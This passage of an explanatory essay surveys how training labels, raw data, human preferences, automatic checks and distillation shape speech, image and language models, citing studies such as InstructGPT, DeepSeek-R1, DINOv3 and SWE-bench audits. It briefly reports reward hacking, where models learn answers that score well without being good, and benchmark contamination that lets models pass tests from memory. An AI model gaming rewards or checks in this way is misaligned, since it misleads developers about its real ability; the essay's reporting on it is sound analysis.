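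The system can also attempt a language for which it has no training transcripts. The user supplies a few recordings with their text, and the model uses them to transcribe the next one. On 32 languages that the team had held back, the average character error was 14.4% with ten examples, against 26.3% for the best model without examples. In German, one of the 32, a model without examples transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas komt als nekstes", which roughly matches the sounds but is misspelled. Given examples, the system spelled "was" and "nächstes" correctly. The examples are also labels, and they supply the writing conventions that raw audio lacks.

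Developers can also run an existing recogniser over raw audio to produce pseudo-labels. OpenAI removed such machine transcripts from Whisper's data because they can harm training, but a filtered set can help. Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a system at NVIDIA that collects freely licensed speech and pseudo-labels it. It lowered the word error rate by 18–40% in Portuguese and 5–16% in Armenian, which they treated as short of labels, and by 2–8% in Spanish, which has plenty. The gains in Armenian and Spanish overlap, so label scarcity is not the only influence. An existing recogniser that makes many mistakes also produces poor pseudo-labels.

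### When raw audio is worth having

Untranscribed audio helps most where transcripts are scarce, and adds little once a system has thousands of hours of varied transcripts. Early signs of this came from experiments on spoken web searches around 2012. Adding more untranscribed recordings to the pretraining raised the share of sentences transcribed correctly from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount of transcribed audio raised it to 71.7%. The system started with only 24 hours of transcripts, but its networks were tiny by later standards and its pretraining method was much cruder than wav2vec 2.0.

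In the best recent comparison, Keren and colleagues fine-tuned two networks, each with 317 million weights, on the same transcripts. One had been pretrained on 491,000 hours of raw audio in about 1,400 languages, and the other on 4.3 million hours in over 1,600. The table gives their character error rates.

| Test recordings | 491,000 hours | 4.3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks in 8 widely spoken languages | 4.1% | 4.1% |
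| Wikipedia sentences read aloud in 102 languages | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Mostly religious readings in over 1,000 languages | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Common Voice | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| Meta's new recordings | 29.1% | 26.4% |

Nearly nine times as much raw audio made no difference for the audiobooks, whose languages have the most transcripts, but it removed 9–15% of the errors elsewhere. The gains were mostly smaller with networks of about a billion weights, ranging from 2% to 13%. Network size can matter more than the amount of raw audio. Google's Universal Speech Model was trained on 12 million hours and got 6.5% of characters wrong at best on the 102-language test. Meta's largest model got 6.2% wrong with about a third of the raw audio and three times as many weights in its encoder.

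Rankings of finished systems are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, run a public comparison that covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026. On short English recordings, Cohere's Transcribe led with a word error rate of 5.42%, and Whisper's third large version had 7.44%. Omnilingual ASR, the best system with an encoder pretrained by a method such as wav2vec 2.0, came 53rd with 8.14%. On German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, Omnilingual ASR had a lower error rate than Whisper (4.39% against 4.81%), but a commercial system from ElevenLabs led with 2.67%.

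Omnilingual ASR ranks low in English partly because it covers so many languages. Srivastav and colleagues show that NVIDIA's recognisers also got worse at English when the company extended them to more languages. The error rate of one rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when it went from 4 languages to 25. Some of the systems ranked above Omnilingual ASR may also have used raw or pseudo-labelled audio at some stage, and companies that sell closed systems seldom publish their training data. The leaderboard still shows that in English, where transcripts are plentiful, a system built on millions of hours of raw audio had no advantage over its rivals.

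## Image recognition: learning from labelled pictures

In the early 2010s, image recognisers learned mainly from labelled pictures rather than from the text that accompanies many photographs on the web. The best-known collection of such pictures is ImageNet. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" comes under "dog".

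### How ImageNet got its labels

According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the team collected pictures by searching for each category's names on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added variants such as "whippet greyhound" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

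Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then received batches of candidate pictures with a definition of the category, and marked the pictures that contained the object. This is much easier than choosing a name for each picture from thousands.

Several people judged each picture, and the number who had to agree depended on the category. Five people might have to agree that a picture shows a Burmese cat, but fewer that it shows a cat. To set these thresholds, the team had at least ten people vote on a first sample from each category and calculated how reliable each pattern of votes was. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

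Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 pictures from the test set by hand and found five errors, a rate of 0.3%. Later reviews estimated much higher rates, partly because the workers who labelled the pictures had confirmed only that an object was present, not that it was the main object or the only listed object in the picture.

### AlexNet

From 2010 the organisers ran an annual competition on part of the collection. The 2012 competition covered 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training pictures. Entrants ran their systems on 100,000 test pictures whose labels the organisers kept secret. A system could make five guesses for each picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures whose label was not among the five.

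The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won with 16.4%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the organisers changed some categories in between. But the number of training pictures had hardly changed (1,261,406 in 2010), so the improvement did not come from more labels. Earlier systems described each picture with features that engineers had designed, such as counts of edges in different directions, and used the labels only to train the last step. AlexNet used the labels to train every layer, and more than a million were enough for this.

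Later networks reduced the error to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

### Why the features carried over

ImageNet's labels were also useful for tasks unrelated to its 1,000 categories. The last layer of a network like AlexNet turns a list of numbers describing the picture, called its features, into a score for each category. Photographs of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds often have the same lawns and sofas in the background, so features that separate the breeds have to record details like ear shape and coat texture. These features also help to recognise a horse or a handbag. Engineers could therefore replace the last layer and train only the new one for their own task, which took far fewer labels than training the whole network.

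*CLIP-Lite* (2021) compares features from several kinds of training on PASCAL VOC, an older test with 20 kinds of object. Features learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labels scored 87.6. Self-supervised methods trained on the same number of pictures scored between 79.4 and 87.9. Two methods that learned from only 118,000 pictures with captions scored 88.2 and 88.7, but annotators wrote those captions for research, so they were much cleaner than web text. On ImageNet's own categories, the network trained on ImageNet's labels still scored higher than the best self-supervised method, 75.6% against 72.7%.

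### From categories to captions

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the method. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts.

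For each batch of pairs, software measures the similarity *s*(i, j) between every picture i and every text j. The loss for picture i is

*L*(i) = −log [exp(*s*(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(i, j)/τ)]

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. This is cross-entropy again, with the texts in the batch as the list of possible answers and the picture's own text as the label. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, and τ is 0.1. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. The software then makes the same calculation for each text, with the pictures as possible answers. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

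For this to work, a caption only has to fit its own picture better than it fits the others, so it can be incomplete or somewhat inaccurate. Training a network to write the caption is harder, because many captions would suit the same picture, and the CLIP team found that matching was much more efficient.

Captions also supply information that a fixed list of categories leaves out. ImageNet might label a photograph of a dog on a boat "Samoyed", while the dog's owner might caption it "Our Samoyed asleep on the Bergen ferry", which also gives the boat, the place and what the dog is doing. Nobody has to decide in advance which of these details matter. To sort pictures into new categories, an engineer writes a short text for each one, such as "a photo of a ferry", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the engineer supplies no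 labelled examples.

The CLIP team tested this on more than 30 datasets. They also found that CLIP lost much less accuracy on unusual pictures than ImageNet-trained networks with the same accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Learning from pictures alone

The main rival to captions is self-supervised training, and its best-known method for images is DINO, from 2021. DINO takes two large crops and several small ones from each picture, and randomly changes their colours or blurs them (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). A student network receives all the crops, while a teacher network of the same design receives only the large ones. Each network turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of unnamed categories, and the student's loss is the cross-entropy between its probabilities for one crop and the teacher's for another. If a small crop contains only a dog's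 ear, the student is trained to match the teacher's output for a large crop that shows most of the dog.

The teacher needs no labels either, because its weights are a running average of the student's. Both networks could reach a loss of zero by giving the same output for every picture. DINO prevents this by subtracting the teacher's average output, so that no single category can dominate, and by exaggerating the remaining differences, so that the probabilities cannot all become equal.

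*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's third and much larger version, a network with 6.7 billion weights trained on about 1.7 billion pictures, with two large and eight small crops of each. As training went on, the network kept getting better at naming what a picture showed, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at marking where things were, because the features of each small patch came to resemble those of the whole picture. The team added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in a copy of the network from earlier in training. This raised the score on a test of labelling every pixel from 50.3 to 55.7.

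### Captions against pictures alone

Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with two networks trained on captions, Meta's Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2. They left all three networks unchanged, training only a simple last layer on labelled examples for the first four tests in the table and comparing the features directly for the other two. Higher scores are better.

| Test | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 |
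|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 88.4 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Naming objects in deliberately difficult photographs | 79.0 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Naming species of plants and animals | 89.8 | 87.0 | 82.7 |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 55.9 | 38.9 | 42.7 |
| Finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark | 60.7 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| Matching street photographs to old ones of Amsterdam | 56.5 | 23.1 | 15.5 |

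The two kinds of training are about equal at naming objects. DINOv3 is far ahead on tasks that depend on position or on recognising a particular building, which captions rarely describe in detail. It also did better at estimating how far away things are.

These networks had learned from different pictures, so the table cannot separate the effect of captions from the effect of the pictures. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same 2 billion web pictures, using the accompanying text only for the CLIP networks. They connected each network to the same language model and scored its answers to questions about pictures. The CLIP networks improved little beyond 3 billion weights. The networks trained on pictures alone kept improving and had the higher average score from 5 billion weights upwards.

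CLIP's clearest advantage was in reading text and charts. At 2 billion weights it scored 36.1 on those questions, against 26.8 for the network trained on pictures alone. Fan and colleagues then used a model that had learned from language to select the 1.3% of pictures that showed charts, tables or documents. They trained the picture-only network on just those, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score rose to 40.4, while its score on general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7. The experiment shows how much the choice of pictures matters, but not whether captions would still have helped, because they did not train CLIP on the same selection.

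In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a much smaller scale, with 10 million pictures and one size of network.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Naming models of car | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Naming species of bird | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Naming species of flower | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Answering questions about text in pictures | 47.5 | 40.0 |
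| Answering questions about documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |

CLIP's lead on cars probably comes from sellers and enthusiasts who write the car's model name beside the photograph. Similar cars therefore have different captions, whereas DINO's training does little to make the network distinguish them. On a second set of ImageNet-style photographs, which researchers use to test robustness, the two models scored about the same (53.0 and 53.5). This suggests that the original CLIP performed well on unusual pictures because its training pictures were varied, and that the captions contributed little.

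Both studies found that captions help with reading text, but their results conflict on charts, where Liu and colleagues found no difference. Their networks were small and scored poorly on charts, so they may have been too weak to show one.

### Outlines that people and models draw together

Some tasks need much more detailed labels than a name. To train a system that finds objects, for example, annotators draw a box round each one or trace its outline. ImageNet's makers found that drawing a box takes much longer than answering a question about it, so they divided the job into three steps. One worker drew a box, a second checked it, and a third checked whether any object still lacked a box.

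Meta divided the work in a similar way for its Segment Anything models, with software drawing most of the outlines. The third version, SAM 3, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues built its training data in four phases (*SAM 3*, 2025).

At first, existing models proposed phrases and outlines, and people accepted or rejected them, checked whether any object was missing, and corrected the failures. This produced 4.3 million labelled pairs of a picture and a phrase, which the team used to train the first SAM 3. That model then proposed the outlines for the next phase. The team also fine-tuned a language model on the annotators' decisions so that it could do the checking while people concentrated on the cases that failed. They retrained SAM 3 six times in the second phase and seven times in the third.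 The third phase extended the data to new kinds of picture, and the fourth covered video.

The table shows the average number of seconds annotators spent on each pair, for pictures of food and drink that neither SAM 3 nor the checking models had trained on.

| Method | All pairs | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw every outline | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| People start from the model's outlines | 86 | 205 | 70 |
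| People check and correct in separate steps | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Models check, people correct | 23 | 152 | 6 |

The model's outlines alone saved almost no time. Most of the saving came from confirming that an object was absent, which was the right answer for 88.5% of the picture-phrase pairs. SAM 3's score rose from 28.3 to 43.0 when the team added, for each picture, 30 phrases that described absent objects and had fooled an earlier model.

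Carion and colleagues also tested how much the human work contributed. A smaller version of SAM 3 scored 23.7 after training on existing public collections. Adding pictures labelled and checked only by models raised the score to 32.8, while adding the collection that people had helped to correct raised it to 45.5. Just 1% of the corrected collection gave 34.0. The comparison favours the corrected collection because its pictures resemble those in the test.

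For the food and drink pictures, labels from models alone eventually worked about as well as labels that people had corrected, but only when the team mixed in corrected data from other subjects. Without that data, they did clearly worse. The full SAM 3 scored 54.1 on the team's main test, against 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. It still does badly on specialised subjects, such as types of aircraft, medical terms and thermal images, until somebody fine-tunes it on a small number of human labels.

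### What still depends on labels

General visual features no longer depend on annotation. For naming objects, DINOv3's features are as good as those of networks trained on captions or labels, and they are better for most tasks that involve position. Even SAM 3, which needed many outlines, started from a network that had learned from 5.4 billion pictures paired with text.

The final task usually still depends on labelled data. DINOv3 scored 88.4% on ImageNet with a last layer trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labels. To detect objects, Siméoni and colleagues left the main network unchanged but trained another 100 million weights on two image collections in which people had drawn boxes around objects. Zero-shot classification avoids training on such labels for things that captions commonly name. DINOv3 cannot do this without captions, so the team used them to train a separate text network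 to match its features.

Human labels also enter less obviously, through the choice of training pictures. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion public pictures from Instagram. Software grouped similar pictures and sampled evenly from the groups, so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. It also searched for pictures resembling those in collections researchers had already assembled for particular tasks. One training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet pictures. The network never received their labels, but each picture was in the collection because workers had agreed that it showed a particular object.

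To measure the effect of selection, the team trained for 200,000 steps on the unselected pictures and on the selected mixture. Selection raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 84.8% to 87.2%, but on plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%. Selection may therefore explain why DINOv3 beat the caption-trained networks on species, although CLIP had beaten DINO on birds when both learned from the same pictures. The full training run was five times as long, and the team did not repeat it on unselected pictures, so the gap might have narrowed with more training.

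## Language models: targets from text, from people and from automatic checks

Different things serve as the label at different stages of a language model's training. In the first stage, the label is the next word of a text. Later, it is an answer that a person wrote or a person's choice between two answers. In the newest stage, it is the result of a program's check on the model's own work.

### Text that labels itself

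In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the label at each point in a text is the next word, so nobody has to annotate anything. The loss is the same as for translation, but there is no source sentence. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 this way on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books.

In pretraining, the target is the next word somebody wrote, and the text may be false or irrelevant. On a page of quiz questions, for example, the words after "What is the capital of France?" may well be "What is the capital of Italy?" A pretrained model that continues with the second question is predicting well, but it doesn't help a person who wanted an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the next-word objective "misaligned" because it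 differs from the objective of following a user's instructions.

Other models wrote some of the text too. DeepSeek did not deliberately collect such text, but its engineers noticed that many web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

### Answers that people write and choose

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test supplied the labels. They first wrote demonstrations, meaning good answers to sample prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model). The team then used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their answers.

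The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to compare and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this set produced at least 200,000 comparisons. The team used them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. The loss for one comparison is

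*L* = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the contractor had preferred the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. This is cross-entropy with two classes, and the label is the person's choice.

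The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked an answer. The model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score as many answers as the developer likes, but its scores are estimates of what people would prefer. A model trained against them for long enough can learn to write answers that score well but aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's team limited this by penalising the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned behaviour.

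The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved the answers, and the reward stage improved them further. On tasks where the prompt contained everything needed for the answer, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

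The relevance of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and both versions did worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Public collections tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but those two kinds of task made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

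Most of the contractors who judged the results had also supplied the training labels, which might have biased the results in InstructGPT's favour, but a separate group who had supplied no training labels preferred it at about the same rate. A preference is a weaker kind of label than a transcript or a translation. The contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices with similar accuracy, 72% for those whose choices it had trained on and 70% for others.

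### Go with and without human moves

When rules determine success, a program can supply the reward. The board game Go was the best-known case before language models, and DeepMind built systems for it both with and without human examples.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned from labelled examples. Silver (2016) describes a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, with the human player's move as the label for each. It predicted 57.0% of expert moves in games it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved the network by reinforcement learning on games against itself.

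AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, did without the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it began from random weights and the rules. Its network gives each possible move a probability and estimates which player will win. Before every move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, returning more often to moves that lead to promising positions. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new and usually better set of probabilities. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

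*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(a) log *p*(a)

where *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, *v* is the network's prediction of *z*, and *p*(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the network and the search give to move a.

The second term is cross-entropy, with the search's probabilities in place of the label. If the network gives three moves probabilities *p* of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them probabilities π of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the gradient for their scores is *p* − π, or (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). Training therefore raises the second move's score and lowers the other two. Like a human label, the search's probabilities correct the score of every move, but only the result of the game comes from outside the system.

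These targets are useful because the network plays far better with the search than without it. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it. On that scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That score does not show how much dropping human games helped, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, its newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more.

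For a fairer comparison, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Since this second network only imitated people, the test shows that self-play beats imitation, but not whether self-play does better with a human start. AlphaGo Master is more direct evidence on that question, because it used the same algorithm and design but also human games and some hand-designed inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The larger network and long training may explain part of the margin, but the human games did not give Master a lasting advantage.

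Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was strong because it was not constrained by the limits of human knowledge. They hoped similar methods would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding.

### Questions with checkable answers

DeepSeek applied the idea to language models with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its engineers trained the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 directly with reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. They suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work or change their approach.

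A program could check the answer to every training question. There were 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 problems from programming competitions, 8,000 bugs to fix in real software, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it ran a set of tests. A further reward encouraged the model to separate its reasoning from its answer.

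A reference answer is a label, but here it only decides the reward. It labels only the last line of a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, not the reasoning before it.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training method, GRPO, compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, ignoring the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the wrong attempts less likely and every token in the right ones more likely, including any pointless or mistaken steps. Over many questions, useful steps become more likely because they appear more often in right attempts.

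If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a question one time in six succeeds at least once in 16 attempts about 95% of the time, but one that solves it one time in a thousand does so 1.6% of the time. According to Guo and colleagues, the model had plausible solutions to choose from because its pretraining text included mathematics and code.

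Training took 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it more often went back over earlier steps in its reasoning. Nobody had trained it on demonstrations of this, though its pretraining text probably contained some.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at tasks without a checkable answer. To build the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the engineers started again from the pretrained model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how they alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores at each stage, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging the answers to general requests.

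| Model | AIME | Graduate-level science | Following exact instructions | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, rewards from checks only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| then rewards from checks | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| then about 800,000 further examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| then rewards from checks and preferences | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

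The supervised stages and the preference rewards made R1 much better at doing what users ask but added little to its reasoning. The finished model scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and 4.3 points lower on science.

Even the preferences came largely from a model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the engineers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They used rewards based on these preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, they relied on human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They left out mathematical proofs, which they found hard to check.

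### What people supply instead of answers

When a model is trained on automatic checks, people write questions and checks instead of answers. For programming, some of that work had already been done. Competition websites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek's engineers had a model write programs that generated test cases. They discarded tests that rejected solutions known to be correct, then selected those that rejected solutions known to be wrong. Programmers who had entered the competitions thus supplied the labels that made the tests reliable.

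Office work has no such archive. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies that sell training data, AI developers now buy packages that combine a task, a simulated workplace to do it in and a way to score the result. An executive at one supplier, Mercor, recalled that annotators once sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs, and later chose between a model's answers. Mercor now recruits specialists such as engineers, lawyers and doctors (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026), and many of them write worked solutions and scoring standards.

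Huxiu gives the example of a manager who writes, "I want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone, please arrange it." The model has to work out from old messages who the person is, check the calendar and book the trip. The supplier therefore builds a working imitation of the company's email, calendar and booking system, which has to update when the model sends an email and reset before the next attempt. Suppliers buy the records of bankrupt companies to fill these systems with realistic material. Many still sell only a recording of the steps one person took, which is much less useful because it can't respond when the model tries something else.

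Scoring is harder still, because an email can be sent successfully to the wrong person. Specialists write a scoring guide that breaks a good result into separate conditions, sometimes 40 or 50 and occasionally more than 100. One published collection covers 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law, with about 22 conditions each. The model gets partial credit for the conditions it meets, so it can learn from an attempt that is only partly right. Some conditions still call for judgement, such as whether the trip suits both people, so a guide reduces disagreement between scorers but doesn't remove it.

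Automatic checks can be wrong even for software, where a program can run the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 Python projects. It scores a model's repair with tests based on the repair that the project's programmers made. OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

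In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. In one task, they required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than a random sample to have unfair tests. Of these, 82 were faulty, or about 16% of all 500 tasks. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept bad repairs.

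Leading models had also been trained on some of the tasks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

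SWE-bench Verified is used to evaluate finished models, but R1 was trained on 8,000 bug-fixing problems that also came from public software projects and used their tests. When a test rejects a correct repair, training makes that repair less likely, while an attempt that happens to guess the name the test expects becomes more likely. More training on such a task strengthens the error, just as adding photographs does when annotators consistently mistake wolves for dogs.

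### Models as a source of labels

Once a model can do a task, developers can use it to produce labels, paying only to run it. The 800,000 examples in DeepSeek-R1's second round of fine-tuning average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, far more than a team of contractors could write. For about 600,000 of them, the engineers had an earlier version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. Developers can thus use a checker's rewards to select labels for ordinary supervised training.

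In distillation, the student model copies whole answers, so it can pick up the teacher's way of working as well as its conclusions. R1's first training stage shows how much can carry over. It used a few thousand demonstrations that started as R1-Zero's solutions that reached the right answer. Annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on these raised the pretrained model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero needed millions of attempts to make. The published results that Dohmatob and colleagues compared included a similar jump after training on 1,000 solutions.

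DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and they reasoned better than the original versions. A developer with full access to the teacher model can go further and train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, much as AlphaGo Zero's network trained on its search's probabilities. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek has used several teachers, each strong in a different field, to train one student.

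The student can copy the teacher's mistakes as easily as its skills, and filtering removes only some of those mistakes. A check on the final answer accepts a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step. It also excludes every question the teacher never solves, so the examples favour what the teacher could already do. Banko and Brill's classifiers had the same problem in 2001, when training on too many of their own labels made them worse.

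The risk is greatest for writing and conversation, where no program can check the answer. If a model prefers long answers, a second model trained on its judgements will probably learn to write long answers, and may pass the habit on if its own judgements are later used for training. DeepSeek's engineers guarded against this by making the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, which they could do only because they knew about the bias. Errors that nobody has thought to look for can build up from one generation of models to the next.

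### Has supervised learning given way?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI is leaving an "era of human data", in which systems train on human writing and then on experts' examples and preferences. They expect the next generation of systems to gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They write that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). They propose using data that improves as the system does, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving a system existing human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

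AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero are good evidence that a system can learn a skill without human solutions, and can sometimes do better than one that copies people. However, AlphaGo Zero had a useful reward from its first game, because even random play produces a winner in Go, whereas R1-Zero needed 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text before it could learn from its own experience.

The claim that progress is slowing is harder to assess because developers keep changing the amounts of text, demonstrations and rewards at the same time. Outsiders cannot tell how a leading model would have performed with more human data and no reinforcement learning.

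Rothschild argues the opposite, that supervised learning still dominates in a wider form. The loss functions support this view for most of the training process. Pretraining, reward models and distillation all use cross-entropy to train a network towards a target, as does AlphaGo Zero. Only the reinforcement learning in InstructGPT and R1 has no target for each token, and it still depends on a reward model trained on labels, or on reference answers and tests.

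Rothschild's reading, though, concerns only how the weights change, while Silver and Sutton are asking where the information comes from. On that question, they are right about mathematics and programming, where the biggest recent gains in reasoning have come from attempts that a program scored. Their case is weaker for writing, advice and most office work, where a model can learn from its experience only as much as the scoring allows, and people still have to decide what a good result is.

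## How the supply of labels decides which systems get built

A task attracts developers when correct outputs are plentiful, checkable and cheap to collect. User demand is not enough, because a developer who can't get labels or score answers has no reliable way to improve a system.

Suppose one company wants to build software that captions videos and can download 100,000 videos that already have captions. Another wants to build software that writes exercise plans for people recovering from injuries and must pay a physiotherapist $50 for each example. If the error falls with a *b* of 0.3 in both cases, as it did for Baidu's speech recognisers, halving it takes about ten times as many examples. The exercise company would pay $5 million for its first 100,000 plans and another $45 million to halve the error. It would also struggle to score the results, since two good physiotherapists may write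 different plans for the same knee injury. Patients might value the plans more than viewers value captions, but the caption software is much more likely to get built.

### Shared tests

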